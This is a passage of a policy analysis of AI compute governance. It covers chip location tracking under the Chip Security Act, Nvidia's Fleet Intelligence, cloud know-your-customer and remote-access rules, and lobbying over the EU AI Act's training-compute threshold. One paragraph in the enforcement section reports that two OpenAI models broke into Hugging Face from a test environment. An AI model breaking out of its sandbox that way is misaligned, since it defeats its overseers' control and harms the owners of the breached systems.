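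Cost is the weakest objection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's cost at $12 million through 2031, for ten more employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, but that figure covers only the duty of companies without export licences to answer the Commerce Department's questions. It excludes the expense of tracking chips under a licence, which CBO did not count as a mandate because nobody has a right to an export licence.

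The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on compute policy, has better figures. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers thought the software update might cost less than $1 million. They estimated that the network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in $12.5 million in revenue about every 15 minutes. Audits and staff would add to the cost, and the expense would be a greater burden for smaller exporters. O'Grady also expected extra components and slower processing, but the June text does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

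The last objection is that the technology won't work reliably. O'Grady argued that delay-based methods were often poor at finding precise locations and that nobody had tested them at scale. He also noted that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company, and BIS could not tell which from a location check. He is right about the shell company, and BIS would still need to find out who the customer is. His point about precision matters less, because in most cases BIS only needs to know that a chip is not in China.

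The demand for testing at scale is harder to meet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls it a catch-22, since nobody can test a system globally without deploying it. A sensible answer would be to start in a few countries where smuggling is common, which the bill allows by letting Commerce vary its requirements by region. Data centres with no outside connection could use audits instead. Rehman wants those audits to be random or at very short notice, like some nuclear inspections, and Commerce would be wise to write that into its rules.

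Nvidia itself seems to have thought the technology would work. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, said in November 2026 that company representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But his account is credible because Nvidia had built such a system by then.

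### Nvidia's own tracker

News of the software came out in December 2025. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* described a customer-installed program that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia offered it first for Blackwell chips, which have better identity verification than earlier generations. The company presented the product, Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for data centres to monitor their chips' health and inventory. Because installation was optional, Nvidia could offer location checks without contradicting its earlier statements about backdoors.

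Few of Nvidia's customers seem to have installed the tracking tool. It covered just over 100,000 chips by the end of November 2026, while Microsoft alone bought an estimated 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Making the tool optional also limits its use against smuggling, because the customers BIS most wants to watch are the least likely to opt in.

Nvidia dealt with part of this problem on 30 November, the day before Huang's interview with House investigators, by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the records would feed into BIS audits. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). On 3 December, Huang cited the tool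 to the Senate as evidence that Nvidia was acting.

The new requirement still leaves a large gap, because smugglers can divert servers soon after they leave the computer maker, and those servers may never reach a neocloud. The Chip Security Act would tie the requirement to the export, whoever the buyer was.

Companies often adopt voluntary standards in the hope that lawmakers will leave them alone, and Nvidia may have hoped for this with its optional tracking software in December 2025. If so, the plan failed. The House committee's unanimous vote came about three months later, and supporters cited the software as evidence for a mandate. "What's missing is a mandatory, standardized requirement to use it," Dorsey wrote. SIA's warning that tracking might be infeasible was also much harder to believe once the largest chipmaker had shown that software could do it. A compulsory tool in May 2025,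 before there were so many reports of smuggling, might have had a better chance of persuading Congress that it didn't need to act.

Nvidia could still benefit from a mandate. It has already built the software, so it would have less work to do than a rival starting from nothing, and Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as compliance. Nvidia would then be running the system that checks its own customers, an uncomfortable arrangement after Megaspeed. The June text calls for a "trusted landmark server" but doesn't define who may run one. If Commerce lets chipmakers do it, GeoComply and the other tracking companies will have to compete with a free product. They may get the market they lobbied for if Commerce insists on independent servers.

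## How have cloud providers responded to duties to identify and report their customers?

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that a company in Beijing is renting it. The cloud provider is in the best position to find that out, so US officials have tried since 2021 to make providers check who their customers are. Trade groups for American cloud providers resisted the early proposals, which would have put nearly all the work on their members. The rule that BIS adopted in November 2026 puts more of that work on foreign competitors.

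### The two proposals of 2024

In January 2024 BIS proposed a know-your-customer duty for American cloud providers. They would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer, keep details such as payment sources and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it, normally within 15 days.

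The duty covered only foreign customers, but providers would have to ask every customer to find out who was foreign. Industry commenters had objected since the Commerce Department first consulted them in 2021, arguing that criminals can pass identity checks with stolen documents and that honest customers might move to foreign providers that ask fewer questions. The 2024 draft partly addressed their objections by exempting providers that ran an approved programme to detect abuse. This exemption would have suited Amazon, Microsoft and Google better than a small hosting company, because they already had large security teams.

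NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, still objected. Its general counsel told Reuters that reporting foreign customers' training runs could deter international collaboration. Microsoft was more comfortable with the principle. In May 2023 it had proposed its own know-your-customer duty for powerful AI services, modelled on banks' customer checks.

The second proposal, in September 2024, covered developers and the owners of large computing clusters. A company would have had to answer BIS's questions every quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations or to acquire a cluster capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the second threshold equalled about 100,000 H100s. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet either threshold. They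 would have described their training runs, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests.

Much of this was familiar to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks. But that promise let them decide what to share and when. Quarterly reports would also have given the government each developer's plans, which is uncomfortable for companies that guard those plans from one another. Republican critics focused on the legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which they thought Biden had stretched well beyond its purpose of securing supplies for national defence.

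BIS had not finished either rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the quarterly reports. The customer checks also rested on an older order, which Trump had signed on his last full day in office in 2021 and did not revoke. Commerce could therefore have completed that rule, but a year later it had not, so cloud providers were free of both duties without having to defeat either in court or in Congress.

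### The Remote Access Security Act

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited China's use of offshore data centres, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes, but the administration abandoned that too, so Chinese companies could keep renting chips they were forbidden to buy. Export law was the main obstacle to stopping them. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Renting out a chip is none of these, and BIS had advised as early as 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is a service, not an export.

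The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to the list. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, when the commerce secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Any ban would require a rule from the Commerce Department, which would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

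The bill's definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Cloud providers have most to fear from the word "negligent", because it might expose them to civil penalties over customers they should have checked more carefully. The bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases.

The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. In the floor debate on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), Bill Huizenga argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, spent much of his time blaming Trump for scrapping the Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Republicans could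 support the bill as a measure against China and Democrats as a rebuke to the president.

The House passed HR 2683 by 369 votes to 22. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). None of them spoke in the debate, so their reasons are not on record.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). A companion bill from Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had been there since December 2025 (wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate has voted on neither, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The OVERWATCH Act, which is in the defence package, also limits remote access and could achieve part of their purpose.

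Lobbying probably contributed to the delay. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that lawmakers had tried and failed four times in about a year to stop China from renting American chips. More than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and their trade associations had disclosed work on those proposals. That figure measures interest more than opposition. But cloud companies earn money from the customers the bill was meant to exclude, and a bill that gets 369 votes in the House does not usually stall in the Senate without opposition.

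### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released a rule on 16 November without waiting for the Senate. The Information had reported in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* that a small group was drafting it. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that BIS used its legal right to skip an advance round of comments. Cloud providers had been able to argue with BIS about the know-your-customer proposal for months, but they had only three days between seeing the text of this rule and having to obey it.

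The first part of the rule concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It works indirectly, by controlling the chips that go into the data centre, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who ships advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires sellers and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. In effect, this makes the customer checks that the bureau never completed in 2024 a condition of getting chips.

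Chips that are already abroad are harder to control this way, because the export has happened. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that a later change of use can also require a licence. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it may need a licence at that point. A data centre that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat is more serious for operators that plan to expand than for those that already have all the chips they want.

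### How much compute is "significant"?

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the score that BIS uses for single chips, added up across all the chips that serve these customers. An H100 scores about 15,800:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{chips}$$

About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s would reach the same total, which is fewer than five full racks.

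To see what a Chinese developer could still do below the limit, divide the score by 16 to get the speed on 16-bit numbers, which is $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. Suppose that the chips run at 40% of that speed for a year, or about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds:

$$0.4 \times (7.5 \times 10^{17}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is almost exactly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so a developer just under the limit could repeat that training run in about five months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, almost three times the limit. The rule would make it slow to train a model like the best Chinese ones of 2024 in a rented data centre, and infeasible to train one like today's best.

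The total combines all of a data centre's customers from the listed countries. It also includes "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering users' requests. BIS seems to have accepted this, since its stated aim is to stop companies from training advanced models. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and the method for calculating the total.

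Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users, need no licence. This exception is valuable to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, and to China's online retailers. It is also difficult for data centres to apply, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

### The five countries and the American exclusion

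The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States need no such licence, provided the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

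The exclusion does not extend to the first part of the rule, so the position of a data centre depends on its owner, its location and its customers:

| Data centre | Licence to receive advanced chips? | Licence to supply Chinese-owned customers above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | No | Yes |
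| In the United States | No | No |

The last row shows a surprising gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. No chip leaves the country, so there is no export to license. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, because its definition depends on where the user is relative to the chip, not on whether the chip crossed a border.

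Some reports describe the rule as effective immediately, because BIS released it three days before the Federal Register published it. These are the dates that matter for companies:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the text |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 1 December 2026 | First monthly reporting cycle begins |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments already on their way |
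| 19 January 2027 | Comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres must have a licence for Chinese-owned customers above the limit |

The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its licence requirements for unpublished model parameters. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal is a large deregulation only in theory. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter that recommends Nvidia's shares, presents it as a huge act of deregulation. But a Malaysian company that could buy chips without a licence in October now needs one.

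### Who gains and who loses

Operators in South-East Asia have lost the most so far. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that lenders have frozen loans for such projects. Operators with no Chinese customers are suffering too, because they have to wait for a licence while nearby American competitors receive their chips.

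Nanos and colleagues also cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. The same article mentions reports that Dell and Supermicro are refusing to deliver machines that buyers in the region had already ordered. These steps go further than the rule requires, since sellers could apply for licences. With two congressional investigations under way, Nvidia may have decided that another suspicious shipment would do it more harm than a lost sale.

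AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators delayed or cancelled after the rule. That equals about 11% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, but the comparison overstates the loss, because cloud contracts usually run for several years and much of the money would have gone to landlords and power companies. Some of the delayed business may also return once licences arrive. The total covers barely two weeks, during which Nvidia was restricting shipments and lenders were reading about the scandal every day, so the rule can't account for all of it.

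Nvidia's loss should be modest while chips are scarce, because if a Malaysian operator can't take its order, Microsoft or Amazon probably will. Server makers are more exposed, because they may have already built machines to a customer's specification and will have to find another buyer.

The large American cloud providers have gained an advantage in five fast-growing markets. They lose some Chinese customers above the limit and have to investigate who owns the rest, but their foreign competitors face the same duties everywhere. In 2024 the industry could complain that a know-your-customer rule would drive business to foreign providers. The 2026 rule largely removes that objection, because any data centre that wants American chips has to check its customers.

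The rule removes Chinese developers' easiest way to train on chips they cannot import. SemiAnalysis expects them to train more at home and run the finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Running models can be spread over many small sites, which makes it much easier to stay under the rule's threshold. But training at home means relying on Huawei's limited output, on H200s that Beijing has discouraged companies from buying, or on smuggled chips. The rule may therefore increase demand for smuggled chips.

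### Lobbying or lower risk?

Microsoft and Amazon had already supported a similar exclusion. In five countries, the November rule gives them much of what they would have gained from the GAIN AI Act's exemption for "trusted" companies. Gayed reads the rule as deliberately favouring American companies over foreign ones, and it resembles the barriers to competitors that Stigler described.

However, there is no public evidence that a cloud company asked for this exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's report, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies that had spent years cultivating the Commerce Department may therefore have had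 less influence than usual. But the largest cloud companies can also get meetings at the Treasury and the White House, so the unusual drafting makes lobbying a less likely explanation for the exclusion without ruling it out.

There are also good security reasons to treat American companies differently. American courts can reach their executives and assets, and a large cloud provider normally keeps its chips in its own buildings instead of reselling them. Trade statistics lend some support to the choice of countries. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers recorded as moving from Malaysia and Indonesia to China were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

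The location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of risk. A new American start-up can use the exclusion, while NTT, a long-established Japanese company with data centres in several of the five countries, cannot. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China. If they are right, an American address is weak evidence that a buyer won't re-export its chips. Biden's Diffusion Rule made cloud providers meet security standards before they could build beyond national quotas, whereas the new exclusion mainly requires a monthly report.

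Lower risk can explain why the rule includes an exemption, but not why the exemption depends on nationality instead of security. A preference for American business explains that better, and officials in this administration may have held that preference without being lobbied. The comment period will test this explanation, because foreign operators have good reason to ask for an exemption based on security standards, and American cloud providers would lose an advantage if BIS agreed.

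## How did companies fight over the training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act?

The EU's main compute rule applies to models, while American compute rules mostly apply to chips. The EU rule covers any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever it was trained. In 2022 and 2023, companies succeeded in keeping general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, out of the AI Act's strictest category. The training-compute threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP resulted from that fight. Companies and governments have been trying to raise it since early 2025, so far without success.

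### What happens above $10^{25}$ FLOP

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train it, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that uses more than $10^{25}$ FLOP must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

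Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law only presumes that a model above the compute threshold has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that capability is not enough and that the model must also pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. That reading would give developers a second ground for contesting classification. In practice, they can contest it with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explained, but they must first notify the Commission and then persuade it.

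The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block within three months but cannot rewrite. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A company that wants a different threshold therefore has to convince one institution, much as a chipmaker has to convince BIS.

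### How the Act came to have a compute threshold

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. For example, it classed systems for sorting job applications as "high-risk" and placed strict duties on their providers. In 2022, lawmakers considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk too, because people could use them for almost anything.

In 2022, OpenAI asked EU lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made AI systems high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper to the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published both the paper and the Commission's record of the meeting, obtained through freedom of information requests. "By itself, GPT-3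 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, and it described its safety measures at length. Lawmakers dropped the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had since changed substantially, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It also told Perrigo that it had backed the Parliament's later decision to create a separate category for "foundation models", with fewer duties. Microsoft and Google had been making similar arguments, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive. The paper did not mention a compute threshold, but once general-purpose models were no longer high-risk by default, lawmakers needed another way to decide which of them should face strict rules.

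In autumn 2023 the Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, favoured extra duties for "high-impact" foundation models, including outside testing. France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in a joint paper they asked for codes of conduct with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI and that the Act should not regulate the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Regulating only applications works well for a model that screens job applicants, but much less well for a model that can find security holes, because a company that builds a product on such a model usually can't inspect or retrain it.

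France and Germany were also protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha, their best-known AI start-ups. Mistral opened a lobbying office that summer, and its advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, the negotiators agreed on light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The three governments kept their codes, but as a way to comply with legal duties that now carried fines. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies then made. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, while Mistral's best model at the time was far smaller. Stigler found a similar result in the lorry weight limits, although no published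 document shows that negotiators chose the threshold to spare Mistral.

### What the meeting records show

Industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, according to *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that the corporate share of meetings in the Parliament was 66%, up from 56% in 2019–22, and that Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day.

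These figures are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because officials writing rules for a new technology would have talked mostly to the people building it anyway. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other watchdogs concluded that lawmakers had "largely exempted" general-purpose AI. That fairly describes what happened to Mistral's 2023 models, but the largest American developers ended up with binding duties that France, Germany and Italy had wanted to avoid.

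The watchdogs had a stronger case when they doubted that the start-ups and the American companies were on opposite sides. In February 2024, weeks before the Parliament's final vote, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose strict rules and would probably have lobbied the same way without Microsoft's money, but ministers who thought they were defending a European alternative to Big Tech were also helping the American companies.

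### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on what counts as an adequate test or a serious incident. It leaves this to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between late 2024 and July 2025, so lobbyists turned their attention to the experts. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the watchdogs' finding that Big Tech had "structural advantages" in the drafting. For instance, model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, while most civil society groups were limited to large plenary meetings. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

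The final Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. By August 2025 the main companies had taken these positions:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Mistral, Aleph Alpha |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

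Meta complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow European AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the chapter that depends on the compute threshold but rejected the two that apply to nearly everyone, and thought the copyright provisions went too far. For some companies, copyright was evidently a bigger problem than safety testing.

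Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have to meet the Act's requirements, so Meta, whose largest Llama models are above the threshold, has to show compliance some other way. Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance either. Only official technical standards give a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

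### Raising the threshold or stopping the clock

France asked the Commission in January 2025 to update the threshold before the duties began that August. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) obtained the French document and noted in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French economy ministry was trying to promote Mistral. By then Mistral had outgrown the exemption it won in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train.

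Many other developers were in the same position, because $10^{25}$ FLOP had become affordable. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 7\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise.

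Microsoft's request was more detailed. Its German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a position paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, on 23 June 2025, according to an entry in Germany's Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The company asked for a threshold of $10^{26}$, ideally before August. It also wanted more time to implement the Code and an end to counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. By July, Germany and France were both pressing for a higher threshold to ease burdens on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France had asked months before Microsoft sent its paper, so the paper can't explain the French position, though it may have helped persuade Germany.

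Other companies tried to delay the rules through a coalition called the EU AI Champions Initiative, which in July 2025 asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. According to the business news site BeBeez, the signatories included founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs, as well as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral, had brought the coalition together. Mistral signed the Code of Practice within weeks of the request.

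The coalition got part of what it wanted. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in mid-2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, by 16 months to December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models, stayed on schedule, as the National Law Review noted. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's burdens, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and thought the EU had mainly given itself more time.

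The Omnibus also did not change the threshold. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission could change the number by itself and preferred to keep it out of the wider reform. It has not used that power, although an internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis (2026), *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated law of July 2026 still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$, and the Commission's website describes it as "currently under review".

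### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties already applied before 2 August 2026, but the Commission could not enforce them until then. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and take a model off the European market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $282 billion, so its maximum fine on that basis would be about $8.5 billion.

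The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has far fewer resources than the companies. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, though that total covers all the EU laws they lobbied on.

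In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, those with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler described the supervision before August as "very cooperative".

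A small unit might welcome a higher threshold because it would have fewer models to supervise. But exempting models just after an incident like this one would be awkward, which may be one reason the Commission hasn't hurried to raise the threshold.

### Is training compute a poor measure of risk?

Critics complain that the threshold catches models that are no longer special and misses models that are dangerous despite being trained with modest compute.

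Technical progress has made the second complaint more serious. Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities without crossing the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model that has already been trained, or spend more compute when the model answers questions. The paper points out that the threshold does not count compute spent on answering. Regulators also have to rely largely on developers' own figures (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)).

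The threshold can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could and should designate it anyway. ESM3 shows why the threshold is inadequate by itself, but the Commission can fix this by using the power the Act already gives it to designate models below the threshold.

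How the number should change depends on what it is for. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it should rise with the largest training runs, which Heim and Koessler estimated were growing fourfold a year. If it is meant to mark a fixed level of capability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues, whose work *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Over the three years since December 2023, the two approaches give:

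$$10^{25} \times 4^{3} \approx 6 \times 10^{26} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{25}}{2^{36/8}} \approx 4 \times 10^{23}$$

Both growth rates are rough estimates, but the results differ by more than a thousandfold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which supports the first approach, and a threshold of $10^{26}$ would fit that definition's intent well. The second approach makes more sense for someone worried about a model that can help make a weapon, because that model doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one.

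CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects more fundamentally that a threshold based on a single measure departs from the Act's principle of regulating all technologies alike. The obvious alternative is to test what each model can do, but benchmarks go out of date quickly, and a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is still a reasonable first filter, but it needs a higher threshold for the general presumption and much more active designation of smaller models. The Commission has so far prioritised only the first. The same internal note that listed the threshold review also put work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside.

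### A better measure or fewer duties?

A company that asks for a higher threshold isn't necessarily trying to escape regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold. According to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025), so did experts who had drafted the Code's risk chapters, and they also wanted enforcement to prioritize new, cutting-edge capabilities.

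It is more revealing to ask whether a proposal could ever give its author more duties.

| Who asked | Request | Could it add duties? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose models | No |
| France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Codes of conduct, no penalties at first | No |
| Microsoft, 2025 | $10^{26}$, with an optional capability test | No, because developers could ignore the test |
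| Mistral and others, 2025 | Two-year pause | No |
| Drafters of the Code's risk chapters, 2025 | Higher threshold, priority for new capabilities | Perhaps, through stricter enforcement |

Of the companies, Microsoft came closest to wanting a better measure than training compute. In its paper, it defended compute as more practical than counting data or investment, but named the kinds of benchmark that could eventually replace compute. It also pointed out that a developer modifying a model just below the threshold might avoid a small safety improvement because the extra compute would push the model over.

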